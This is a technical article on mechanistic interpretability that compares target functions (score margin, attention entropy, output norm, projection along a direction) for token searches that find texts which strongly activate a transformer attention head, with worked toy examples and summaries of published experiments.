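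Entropy is at its maximum when the attention pattern is uniform, and its gradient there is zero, so a method that only follows the gradient can stall if it starts from a diffuse pattern. A discrete search can still make progress because it runs the model on each candidate text, and any swap that makes the scores unequal lowers the entropy. The gradient gives almost no information about which swaps to try at this stage, so the first rounds should draw candidates at random or from the model's predictions.

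### Repairs and what they cost

Fixing the text length and query position removes the advantage of short texts and early queries, but the result then applies only to that length. A head that is sharp with 12 tokens may be diffuse with 1,000, and a short text cannot contain a match between distant tokens. Vig and Belinkov describe a head that makes such matches by attending to words in repeated phrases. It had one of the lowest average entropies in GPT-2 small (0.41 nats) and the longest average distance between query and key (14.2 tokens).

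One way to remove the sink is to leave out the first position, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, and compute their entropy. This puts the toy texts in a more sensible order, with C at 0.09 nats, D at 0.19, and A and B both at 0.69. But rescaling can turn a negligible amount of attention into a sharp pattern. If the start token's score in text C rose from 0 to 10, the key's weight would drop from 0.96 to 0.002, yet the rescaled entropy would still be 0.09. Vig and Belinkov dealt with this by skipping every query that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token.

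Using the largest weight outside the sink, without rescaling, requires no such threshold. This weight is 0.96 in text C, 0.91 in D, 0.42 in A and 0.002 in B. It is the attention weight from the query-key search with the key position left open, so the search can also use the margin of the best pair for its gradients. Sharpness as a separate target then adds little beyond letting the search find the key position.

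Excluding the first position may not remove every sink. *Surgery* (2026) defines the sink as whichever token receives the most attention, which is usually but not always the first. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated tokens also attract a lot of attention, apparently because the same few neurons give both the first token and repeated tokens unusually long vectors. Unconstrained searches often repeat tokens, so one should check whether the attended token still receives attention when the query changes.

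Deleting the start token from the input is riskier than ignoring it in the target. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with a start token fixed at the beginning of every context. Removing the token eliminated the sinks but raised the model's loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the model's behaviour without the token is poor evidence of how it normally works. Ignoring the sink may also discard information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the model's output.

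Sharpness can also be a constraint on a search that maximises something else. For example, a researcher could maximise the size of the head's output and accept only texts in which one position outside the sink receives at least half of the attention. This makes the source of the output easy to identify. However, the threshold is arbitrary, and the constraint rules out texts in which the head combines information from several tokens. The constraint also adds almost nothing to a search that maximises the margin, because any positive margin means a weight above one half.

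### Heads that average over many tokens

Some heads attend diffusely when they are active. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) shows a head in GPT-2 small that spreads its attention roughly evenly over the previous words, except the first. The weights decline with distance, and they seem to depend little on the words themselves, because nearly all the query vectors are alike. Such a head may have no particular text that activates it, and searching for either high or low entropy would be misleading.

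The answer is clearer for Ran-Milo's artificial task. If the trigger is at position 8, the head should average over seven tokens. With no attention on the start token, this gives an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95 nats. At positions without a trigger, nearly all the attention goes to the start token, so the entropy is close to 0. A search for the sharpest pattern would therefore return texts in which the head is inactive.

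Maximising entropy would work better for this head, but it has its own trivial solution, since a text whose keys are all alike produces a uniform pattern whether or not the head is doing anything useful. A more direct target is the attention that leaves the sink. Its log-odds are

log( (1 − a_i1) / a_i1 ) = −M_i1

so the search only has to minimise the score margin of the first position, with the query position and length fixed. This finds triggers both for heads that select one token and for heads that average over many, and the rescaled entropy of the other positions then shows which kind the head is. The approach presupposes a head that normally rests on its sink, which a sample of ordinary text can confirm before the search begins.

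## Maximising the size of the head's output

A head can turn its attention away from the sink and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. The size target measures what the head actually adds. It is the length of the output vector at a chosen query position:

‖o_i‖ = ‖Σ_j a_ij u_j‖

As with sharpness, the researcher has to fix only the query position and the text length. In the toy example, the winner is text C:

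| Text | Longest source vector | Head output | Size of output | Size / longest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | (0.016, 0) | 0.016 | 0.01 |
| B | 1.41 | (0.102, 0.002) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| C | 10 | (0.002, 9.65) | 9.65 | 0.96 |
| D | 6 | (5.46, 0) | 5.46 | 0.91 |

Text A has the highest raw score, but its query gives equal attention to two tokens with opposite source vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). These cancel, leaving an output of size 0.016 that comes from the start token. Text B has the sharpest pattern, but its output is small because nearly all its attention goes to a token with a short source vector. A search on size therefore gains little by strengthening an attention sink, and it needs no special rule to exclude one.

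### The longest source vector sets the limit

The last column of the table can never exceed 1, because attention forms a weighted average:

‖Σ_j a_ij u_j‖ ≤ Σ_j a_ij ‖u_j‖ ≤ max_j ‖u_j‖

The first step holds by the triangle inequality, since a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths. The second holds because the weights are positive and sum to 1, so the middle term is a weighted average of the lengths ‖u_j‖ and can't exceed the largest of them.

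A text can fall short of the limit at either step. Text A loses nearly everything at the first step because its vectors point in opposite directions, even though their average length is 1.21. Text B loses nearly everything at the second step, where the average length is only 0.10. To get close to the limit, a text needs either one large source vector with the attention concentrated on it, or several large source vectors that point the same way.

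The second option allows an uninformative solution. If every position that the query attends to has the same source vector u, the output is u, whatever the attention weights are. A text that repeats one token can therefore produce a large output without any match between query and key. Attention to the start token and differences that earlier layers introduce between the copies both weaken this effect. Still, it is sensible to allow each token only once, or at least to distrust a highest-scoring text with many repetitions.

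For a head in the first layer, one can compute the source vector of every token at every position, and no text can give the head an output longer than the longest of these vectors. In deeper layers, the only general limit is the largest singular value of the OV matrix times the length of the longest x_j, and perhaps no text reaches it.

### Measuring after the output weights

Implementations usually mix the value vectors before applying W_O, which gives a lower-dimensional vector z_i = Σ_j a_ij W_V x_j. In GPT-2 small, z_i has 64 components and o_i has 768, so maximising the norm of z_i may seem like a convenient alternative.

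But the length of z_i is as arbitrary as the length of a query or key, because the output matrix W_O can undo any invertible change of basis in the value vectors, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves. Suppose z_i is (3, 0) for one text and (0, 2) for another, and W_O preserves lengths. If we multiply the second component of every value vector by 4 and divide the matching column of W_O by 4, the outputs still have lengths 3 and 2, but the lengths of z_i become 3 and 8. A search that maximises the length of z_i would then prefer the second text instead of the first.

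*Same Function, Different Gradients* gives the simplest case, which is to multiply a head's value weights by a factor c and its output weights by 1/c. This doesn't change the order of texts for one head, but it makes comparisons between heads meaningless. Rotary position embeddings restrict the changes of basis for queries and keys, but not those for values and outputs. In models where several heads share one value matrix, *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that a change of basis still preserves the model's function if the output matrices of all those heads compensate for it.

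Sandoval-Segura and colleagues nevertheless measured head outputs before W_O, because W_O mixes all the heads into a shared space where they can cancel. On three models they also tried the length after W_O. While keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, they could remove an average of 8.3% of heads using the length after W_O and 8.6% using the length before it. Training apparently doesn't produce extreme coordinates, at least in these models. But the test compared heads by their average outputs, whereas a search compares texts for one head and can exploit any direction the coordinates happen to stretch.

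The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, can rewrite a head's weights so that W_O no longer changes lengths. It takes the singular value decomposition of the OV matrix and puts all the singular values into W_V. The length of the head's output can then be measured before applying W_O, which takes less computation.

### Removing the constant part

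Many models add a learned bias b_V to every value vector. Since the attention weights sum to 1, this adds the same vector to the head's output in every text:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j + W_O b_V

The constant can mislead a search. If it is (5, 0), a text that contributes (1, 0) gives a total length of 6, one that contributes (0, 2) gives 5.39, and one that contributes (−2, 0) gives 3. The search would choose the text with the smallest contribution because that contribution points in the same direction as the constant.

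TransformerLens solves this by moving the value biases of all heads into a single bias for the layer. In many models, the normalisation step ends by adding a learned vector β to every x_j, so each output contains the constant W_O W_V β even if the model has no value biases. TransformerLens removes this constant too. Without the two constants, the output is still a weighted average of source vectors, and the limit from the previous section still applies.

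In models with softmax-1 or a learned sink outside the text, the bias's contribution varies in proportion to the total attention weight on the text's tokens. Subtracting it would hide a real change in what the head writes, so it makes sense to record the output's length both with and without it.

Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of a vector's components before the next layer reads it. Any part of the head's output that adds the same number to every component therefore has no effect on later layers, but it still counts towards the output's length. TransformerLens removes this part by centring the weights that write to the residual stream. This correction does not apply to RMSNorm, a common variant that does not subtract the mean.

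### The gradient follows the current output

The length is the square root of o · o, so its gradient with respect to the output is

∂‖o‖/∂o = o / ‖o‖ = ô

where ô is the unit vector along the current output. If a token swap changes the output by Δ, the predicted gain is ô · Δ. The search thus looks for swaps that add more of what the head is already writing.

For example, suppose the current output is (2, 0). One swap would change it to (3, 0), and the predicted gain of 1 is correct. Another would change it to (0, 5). Here Δ is (−2, 5), so the predicted gain is −2, but the length rises by 3. A shortlist based on gradients would probably leave out this better swap.

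This error always goes in the same direction. The length of the new output is at least its component along ô, so the true gain is never smaller than ô · Δ. The gradient can overlook swaps that turn the output in a new direction, but it does not overrate any swap at this step. (A real search also has to estimate Δ through the earlier layers, and that estimate can be wrong either way.)

Two further gradients show how the attention weights affect the start of a search:

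∂‖o_i‖/∂u_j = a_ij ô  and  ∂‖o_i‖/∂s_ij = a_ij (ô · u_j − ‖o_i‖)

By the second formula, more attention to a position increases the output's size only if that position's source vector extends further along ô than the output does. Both gradients are also proportional to the attention weight. In text B, the gradient has length 0.995 for the start token's source vector and 0.002 for the key token's. When a sink receives most of the attention, the gradient is mainly towards lengthening the sink's source vector, which changing the text may barely affect. A search should therefore start from ordinary text in which the head already produces a fairly large output.

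### Heads with several behaviours

Luger and colleagues describe a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three unrelated things. The tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It does the same with long words split into parts such as "interpret" and "ability". It also attends from a line break to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Among the token pairs with the largest outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters.

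A search on output size could end in any of these behaviours, depending on where it starts. Suppose a head has two behaviours, which write (5, 0) and (0, 4) at full attention. Dividing attention between them gives a weighted average of the two outputs, so as attention shifts gradually from the second behaviour to the first, the output's length falls from 4 to 3.12 before rising to 5. A search that accepts only improvements can remain at 4 unless a single swap shifts enough attention to bring the length above 4.

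Splitting attention between different source vectors can shrink the head's output, whereas a query-key score can keep rising as a text combines more matches. For example, two perpendicular source vectors of equal length, with half of the attention each, produce an output 71% as long as either would with all of the attention. Searches that maximise output size should therefore tend to find one behaviour at a time, though nobody appears to have tested this.

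The output's length does not show which behaviour the search has found. Two runs that both reach a length of 4 may have found the same behaviour or different ones, so each run should store the output vector along with the text. Vectors that point in different directions may come from different behaviours, but they may also come from a single copying behaviour, because a head that copies information writes in a different direction for each thing it copies. Luger and colleagues found another head that does roughly this, copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and its outputs formed one continuous cloud.

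To look for further behaviours, one can take the unit direction d of an output already found and maximise the length of the part of the head's output o that is orthogonal to d, ‖o − (d · o)d‖. For a copying head, this may only produce a long series of texts that each copy a different word.

### Where the measure comes from

Earlier studies had treated a large attention weight as a sign that a token contributed a lot. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a norm-based analysis that instead measures the length of the weighted source vector, ‖a_ij u_j‖, for each attended token.

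They applied it to BERT-base, a model that reads text in both directions, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the standard deviation of the source vectors' lengths was on average 22% of their mean. For [SEP], the token that marks the end of a passage, the rank correlation between attention weight and length was −0.69. This token received a lot of attention but added little to the heads' output. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so a word's weight barely predicted the length of its vector.

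Rarer words had longer source vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the average length of its vector, and 0.06 with its average attention weight. If the same holds in other models, a search on size will tend to select rare tokens whether or not they are especially relevant to what the head does. Comparing the winning token's source vector with those of equally rare tokens would help. The measured lengths include the value bias, however, and might vary more or less without it.

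Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, where attention can show which German word corresponds to an English one. In the best layer, weighted lengths gave an error rate of 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for attention weights alone (both averaged over five training runs). That layer also had the largest average weighted length. Choosing the single head with the largest average gave error rates between 23.6% and 25.7% in four runs, but 77.5% in the fifth.

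Those results came from matching the attention to the English word the model had just read. When the researchers matched it to the word the model was about to write, the layer with the largest average had an error rate of 83.0%, while the best layer reached 41.4%. Size could be used to find a layer that was doing something useful, but not to identify which task it was doing.

#### Later corrections

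A year later, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), the same group estimated how much of each position's new vector comes from other tokens. In BERT-base, the estimate was 97.1% by attention weights and 85.2% by the lengths of the weighted source vectors. It fell to 22.3% when they included the existing vector in the residual stream, to which the attention output is added, and to 18.8% when they also included normalisation. These figures combine all the heads of a layer, so a single head's output may be even smaller relative to the existing vector.

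A large head output may change the residual stream only slightly. The ratio of ‖o_i‖ to the length of the residual vector gives a better idea of the effect, but it is a poor target because the search could raise it by shortening the residual vector. It is safer to maximise ‖o_i‖ and report the ratio.

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) raises two objections to norm-based analysis. The first is that it ignores direction. In text A, the key token and the other token each have a weighted length of 0.60, so both seem to contribute a lot, although their vectors cancel. This objection is weaker against the size of the whole output, which is measured after the head adds the vectors.

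Their second objection applies in full. A few components of the residual stream often have very large values, and these dominate the Euclidean length because it squares every component. If one component of a 768-component vector is 20 and the others are 0.5, that one component accounts for 68% of the squared length but only 5% of the sum of absolute values. Ferrando and colleagues therefore used the sum of absolute values, and measured how close each token's contribution is to the total output. In tests that delete the words a method ranks as important, their approach did better than gradient-based methods on three models and four datasets.

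Whether the outlying components matter depends on what is being compared. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures how much a token's vector changes when another token's value vector is left out. Neither correcting for the outlying components nor replacing the distance measure noticeably changed its scores. The paper suggests this is because it compares each token's vector only with an altered version of itself. A search on size compares outputs from different texts, so the outlying components may matter there. Ranking the best texts again without the few largest components would show whether those components affect the order.

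### A first survey of an unknown head

Maximising output size is most useful when a researcher knows almost nothing about a head, because it does not require choosing a key position or a direction. It also does not count attention to a sink as activity, as maximising sharpness does.

The removal experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues support this use. They could remove an average of 4.6% of heads across 14 models before accuracy fell by more than 1% when they measured inactivity by the weight on the first token. They could remove 12.2% when they used the best alternative for each model, which was usually based on output length. Choosing the best of eleven alternatives favours the second figure, but relative output length was among the top three measures in 13 of the models. It was also more stable across benchmarks. In one model, the threshold for flagging 15% of heads varied between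 three benchmarks from 0.44 to 0.47 for relative output length, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 for the first-token weight.

They divided the length of each head's value vectors by the average for its layer because raw lengths differ greatly between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1.0 could come from the head with the longest vectors in the first layer or the head with the shortest vectors in the last layer. For the same reason, a search result is easier to judge as a multiple of the head's largest output on ordinary text.

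A large output may still have no effect on the model's predictions. Another head in the same layer may write the opposite vector, so that the two cancel before any later layer reads them. Later layers may also be insensitive to the direction in which the head writes. This is one possible reason for the weak results that Liu, Joshi and colleagues got with heads selected by output length.

The length of the output also has no sign, so the search treats an output o and its opposite −o alike. A head that makes the word "dog" more likely can have an output of the same length as a head that makes it less likely by the same amount. Distinguishing them requires measuring the output along a fixed direction.

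## Maximising the head's output along a chosen direction

Because a head's output is a weighted sum of source vectors, its component along a chosen direction d is a weighted sum of ordinary numbers:

d · o_i = Σ_j a_ij (d · u_j) = Σ_j a_ij g_j, with g_j = d · u_j

The number g_j is how far the source vector at position j extends along d, and the target is the attention-weighted average of these numbers. In the toy example d is (1, 0), so g_j is the first component of each source vector:

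| Text | g of start | g of key | g of other | Output along d | Size of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 9.65 |
| D | 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 5.46 | 5.46 |

Text D wins with 5.46. Text C has the longest output, but almost all of it lies along the other component.

This target makes a head look more like a neuron than the other three do. Substituting u_j = W_O W_V x_j gives g_j = r · x_j, where r = (W_O W_V)ᵀ d is the same at every position. The head's output along d is the average of the g_j weighted by attention, so it can't exceed the highest g_j in the text.

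Maximising the output along d avoids two difficulties with the size target. A value bias adds the same amount to the output along d in every text, so it can't change which text scores highest. The target is also linear in the output, so a swap that changes the output by Δ changes the target by exactly d · Δ, even if it changes the output's direction.

### Where the direction can come from

A head can write along only some directions. In GPT-2 small, W_O maps a head's 64 components to 768, so all of the head's outputs lie in a 64-dimensional subspace. On average, a random unit vector has only a twelfth of its squared length in that subspace, and the part outside it has no effect on the target.

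The outputs of whole attention layers are restricted too. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the effective rank of layer outputs, which is high when the outputs vary about equally along all directions. The effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention layers, compared with about 90% for feed-forward layers and the residual stream. So before starting a search, it is worth checking how much the head's output varies along d on ordinary text.

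#### Output tokens

The easiest direction to interpret is a token's unembedding vector. The model computes each token's next-token logit by taking the dot product of the final normalised vector with that token's unembedding vector. Searching along the vector for "dog" therefore means looking for text in which the head directly raises the logit of "dog". The difference between two unembedding vectors is often a better choice, because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

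This choice assumes that the head affects the prediction directly, rather than through later layers. That holds for the head analysed in *Copy Suppression*, which is near the end of GPT-2 small and affects the model's loss mostly through the direct path. The assumption is less plausible for early heads. Liu and Deng counted the autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B whose output direction pointed to a coherent group of tokens. The share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. In two Gemma 2 models, the share was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, but those models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so an early feature may simply match the token it came from.

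A researcher who does not know which token to choose can start from the head's outputs on ordinary text. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) collects these outputs over many texts and picks the unembedding vector with the largest sum of absolute dot products with them. It then fits the outputs using all the vectors chosen so far, subtracts the fit, and picks the next vector from what remains. The older logit lens, which compares a single internal vector with every unembedding vector, amounts to one step of this procedure on one text. In Mistral-7B, the procedure found a head whose top tokens were all months and another whose top tokens were nationalities.

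Basile and colleagues also ranked heads by how well country names explained each head's output, then reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably worsened answers to trivia questions about countries and had less effect on answers to other questions. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens worsened both kinds of answer equally, and reversing random heads had little effect.

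A similar test with toxic words gave a smaller advantage. Reversing 32 heads reduced toxic replies to 49% and 66% of their original number on two benchmarks, compared with 68% and 71% for the logit lens. With eight heads, the logit lens did slightly better on one benchmark. Both tests support choosing directions from many outputs together. But because the procedure ranks vectors by absolute values, it can as easily pick a token the head suppresses as one it promotes.

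#### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

Sparse autoencoders offer directions that need not correspond to any output token. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them on attention layers in models with up to 2 billion parameters. They joined the outputs of all heads in a layer end to end, before multiplication by W_O. The activation of a latent, before its bias and threshold, is then a sum with one term per head, and each head's term splits by source position:

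w · z_i = Σ_j a_ij (w · W_V x_j)

Here z_i is the head's output before W_O, and w is the part of the latent's encoder vector that applies to this head. The sum has the same form as the projection target, with w · W_V x_j in place of g_j. The length of z_i depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, but the sum has a fixed meaning because the autoencoder learned w in those same coordinates.

The encoder vector determines when a latent is active, and the decoder vector describes what the latent contributes to the output. Multiplying the head's part of the decoder vector by W_O gives a direction d in the residual stream. Using the encoder vector or the decoder vector can favour different texts, so a researcher should report which one the search used.

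Such directions help most with heads that do several things. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten latents most strongly associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. One head both copies digits and completes web addresses, and removing it damaged each task more than removing any other head in its layer. A search along the latent for digit copying targets only that role.

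Wang and colleagues later found that 87% of the latents in a million-latent autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. A dead latent is a poor target because its direction is probably one in which the layer writes very little. The team reduced the share of dead latents to below 1% by initialising the latents' directions inside the subspace that the layer uses and changing the optimiser.

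A latent may also depend on several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacement layers made of thousands of small heads, each of which writes along a single direction. A small head's activation is exactly a sum of attention weights, each multiplied by one number for its source. About 25% of the small heads corresponded to several original heads. One of them, which predicts "you" where an earlier passage continued that way, was split almost equally between two heads of Pythia-160M. Maximising one original head's share of such a small head may produce text in which the other original head does nothing, and the model may not normally use them that way.

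*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies an image model, trains a separate encoder for each head to avoid mixing them. That makes the target easier to define but could hide a feature that exists only across heads. Neither design shows whether a latent is a genuine feature or an artefact of reconstructing the activations. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that one can't tell these apart without a known correct answer.

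#### Later components and singular vectors

A direction can also come from a component that reads the head's output. For a neuron, the direction is its vector of input weights. For a later head with a given query vector x, the score is linear in the key vector, so the direction is W_QKᵀ x, where W_QK is the later head's QK matrix. This choice suits heads whose output matters because later heads match their queries against it, such as heads that mark "Sally" as the name after "Aunt". It assumes that the query is typical and that the layers in between leave the signal largely intact.

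The last option requires no hypothesis about what the head is for. The singular value decomposition of the OV matrix is

W_O W_V = Σ_r σ_r p_r m_rᵀ

and choosing d = p_1 gives g_j = σ_1 (m_1 · x_j). This is the direction along which the head can amplify its input most. But the vectors in real text may have almost no component along m_1, in which case the head rarely uses its strongest direction. The sign is arbitrary too, because reversing both p_1 and m_1 leaves the matrix unchanged, so a researcher should search in both directions.

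### Heads that suppress tokens

The head in *Copy Suppression* shows why the sign matters. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The head's weights indicate that this is its usual behaviour, since for 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token is among the ten whose logits fall most. The same was true in 78% of cases where the head attended strongly to a token in ordinary text.

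Suppose d points along the unembedding vector of "love", and g is −6 for "love" and 0.1 for the start token. Maximising the output along d would move all the attention to the start token, for a value of 0.1, and return text in which the head is inactive. Maximising along −d would instead find text in which the head attends to "love", for a value close to 6.

Maximising the absolute value would cover both signs, but the search might settle on whichever sign its starting text favoured. Running a separate search for each sign avoids this. Both signs can be important in the same model. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) tested all the heads of Llama 3 8B Instruct for their effect on words the model had been told to avoid. Most had almost no effect, but a few strongly suppressed or promoted the forbidden word, by up to 4 logits.

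Suppressed tokens are harder to discover by inspecting outputs than promoted ones. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that the tokens its latents promoted most were related to a concept, while those they demoted most were largely uninterpretable. Testing a hypothesis about a particular word is easier. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) took one head of Gemma 3 12B and replaced only the part of its output that came from the answer tokens with the value that part had without the negation. The log-probability of the original answer rose by 0.129 nats and that of the alternative fell by 0.028. The effect is small, but it shows that the contributions of particular source tokens to a head's output can lower the log-probability of a particular answer.

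Attention and signed output can also develop at different times. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed suppressing heads through the training of three Pythia models. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". They measured each head's attention to the second "John" and its output along the direction for "John":

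| Model and stage | Attention to repeated name | Output along its direction |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, lowest accuracy | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 160M, 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 160M, end of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M, lowest accuracy | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 410M, next measurement | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| 410M, end of training | 0.336 | −2.10 |

At the second measurement, the head in the 160M model had reached 91% of its final attention but 22% of its final output. In the 410M model, attention was more than twice its final value, while output was 12% of its final value. Judged by attention alone, both heads would have seemed fully developed. These figures are averages over prompts rather than results of a search, and some of the later growth in output may reflect longer vectors throughout the model. They are still clear evidence that a head can attend strongly to the right token without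 producing a large output in the relevant direction.

### When to divide by the output's length

A large output along d may be a small part of a much larger output. The cosine, (d · o_i) / ‖o_i‖, is the natural measure of whether the head writes along d and little else. It lies between −1 and 1.

The cosine is a poor target on its own. In the toy example, texts A and D both have a cosine of 1.000, although A's output is more than 300 times shorter than D's. Text B's cosine is also within 0.001 of 1, even though the head puts nearly all its attention on the start token. Because the cosine divides by the output's length, a search can raise it by removing the parts of the output that point in other directions, even if almost nothing remains.

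It is usually better to maximise d · o_i and report the cosine of the winning text. One can also maximise the cosine among texts whose output vector exceeds a minimum length, such as half the longest found on ordinary text. This helps separate two behaviours whose directions overlap, because a long output from the wrong behaviour can have a larger component along d than a shorter output from the right one.

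### The value path and the attention path

A change in the text can affect the target through the source vectors or through the attention weights. To a first approximation, the change in the target is

Δ(d · o_i) ≈ Σ_j a_ij Δg_j + Σ_j g_j Δa_ij

The first sum is the value path, in which the attended positions supply more of d. The second is the attention path, in which attention moves towards positions that supply more of d. The derivative with respect to g_j is simply a_ij. For the score, the derivative has the same form as for the output's length, with d in place of ô:

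∂(d · o_i)/∂s_ij = Σ_m g_m ∂a_im/∂s_ij = a_ij (g_j − d · o_i)

More attention to position j increases the output only if g_j is above the current average. For the key in text D, the derivative is 0.909 × (6 − 5.46), or 0.49. If the key's weight rose to 0.999 and the other positions contributed nothing, the average would be 5.994 and the derivative only 0.006. The derivative through the value path would then be 0.999, near its maximum of 1.

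The attention path also vanishes at positions that receive almost no attention, and when all the attended positions have similar g_j. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves the corresponding result for the effect of a score on a model's logits. In image transformers, Lovisotto and colleagues measured much smaller gradients through the weights than through the values.

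A search can therefore improve the token at the position the head attends to without revealing much about why the head attends there. Suppose a head starts out attending almost entirely to the previous token. The gradient will favour replacing that token with one that has a higher g_j, and the query token may remain whatever it was in the random starting text. The search would return the same text for another head that had the same OV matrix and always attended to the previous token, so the result describes the OV matrix, even though it looks like a description of the whole head.

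### Adding a score margin

The remedy is to include the attention match in the target:

J = d · o_i + μ min(M_ij, c)

Here M_ij is the score margin of a chosen key position, μ sets its weight, and c is a ceiling. With c = 3, the extra term stops growing once the key receives 95% of the attention, and the search then improves only the output along d.

For example, suppose a query attends to three positions. The start token has a score of 0 and g = 0, the key has a score of 0 and g = 6, and a distracting token has a score of 5 and g = 1. The distractor receives 99% of the attention. The search can choose between two swaps. One replaces the distractor with a token that has the same score but g = 2. The other replaces the query token and raises the key's score to 3, leaving the other scores unchanged. With μ = 0.5, the values are:

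| Text | Attention on distractor | Attention on key | Output along d | Margin of key | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 | −5.01 | −1.48 |
| New distractor | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.01 | −5.01 | −0.49 |
| New query token | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.59 | −2.01 | 0.58 |

A search on the output alone chooses the new distractor, while a search on J chooses the new query token. If another query swap raised the key's score by another 3, the output would reach 4.65. To match this, the search on the output alone would have to find a distractor with g above 4.6.

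The margin term also changes which candidates are shortlisted. For the output alone, the gradient predicts a gain of 0.99 from the new distractor and only 0.10 from the new query token, so a search might never test the query token, even though its actual gain is 0.56. With the margin term, the query token's predicted gain rises to 1.60.

If the query token comes last, the search can avoid part of this error without a margin. Changing the query leaves the keys and all the g_j unchanged, so each new query requires only a new softmax and weighted sum. Kramár and colleagues used a similar correction, but their estimates were still approximate, whereas this calculation is exact because the target is linear in the weights. However, it helps only with query tokens that the search has already decided to test.

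One drawback of the margin term is that it requires choosing a key position, perhaps the one with the highest g_j outside the sink. It also assumes that the head selects one token. For a head that averages over many tokens, it is better to add the negative margin of the start token. The right value of μ depends on the typical size of the head's output. Nobody appears to have tested the combined target in a token search.

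### Does the direction presuppose the answer?

To choose the direction d, we have to decide in advance what to look for. A search along the unembedding vector for "dog" returns some text for every head, including heads that have nothing to do with dogs. Someone who sees only that text may conclude that the head's purpose is to produce "dog". If a head has several roles, a correct result for one direction can also hide its other roles.

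A direction fixed in advance allows the search to fail. If the head's longest output is 10 and the search can raise its output along d only to 0.5, the head probably makes little use of d. The same is probably true if random directions within the head's subspace give values as high as d does. A search that maximises only the output's size can't fail in this way, because any long output counts as a success whatever it contains. Testing a fixed direction can work, as Basile and colleagues showed with country names. They selected the heads on one set of questions, and the predicted damage appeared on another.

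The objection therefore rules out using a single direction to discover what an unknown head does. It is much weaker when the researcher already has a specific claim, such as that the head suppresses repeated names. The researcher can then search for the text that best supports the claim, and the maximum indicates how strongly the head can behave this way.

### The closest target to tested practice

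Researchers have already used token searches to maximise language models' activations along directions and the activations of latents, so this target is closer to what has been tested than the other three. In the nearest experiment, Thompson and colleagues drew 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B. They used EPO to maximise the normalised residual stream along each direction and compared the results with a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. EPO reached higher values than the scan when fluency was not limited. Among EPO's texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the values were broadly similar to the scan's, but slightly lower.

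To apply this method to a head, one would replace the residual stream vector with o_i and leave the rest of the search unchanged. ADAPT could similarly maximise a latent trained on attention outputs. The results may still differ, because the residual stream sums the outputs of every earlier component. If one head's attention is stuck, a search on the residual stream can raise the target through other heads or neurons, but a search on that head's output cannot.

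## Checking that the text found shows what the head does

Whichever target a search maximises, the text and value it returns don't show why the value is high. The text may contain what the head normally responds to, or the search may have found a shortcut, such as a sink, a repeated token or a combination of matches that ordinary text never contains. The checks below help to tell these cases apart. The first doesn't require running the model again.

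### Scoring each text under all four targets

A single run gives the attention scores, the weights and the head output, so a researcher can also score each text under the targets that its search did not maximise. For the toy head, the results are:

| Text | Raw score of key | Margin of key | Entropy (nats) | Size of output | Output along d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −0.31 | 1.02 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
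| B | 0 | −6.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 4 | 3.31 | 0.18 | 9.65 | 0.002 |
| D | 3 | 2.31 | 0.37 | 5.46 | 5.46 |

Text A has the highest raw score but a negative margin, so other tokens match the query about as well as the key does. Text B has the sharpest attention pattern but a margin of −6, so the attention must be going to a different position. Text C has the longest output vector, but hardly any of it lies along d, so the head is doing something other than what d represents.

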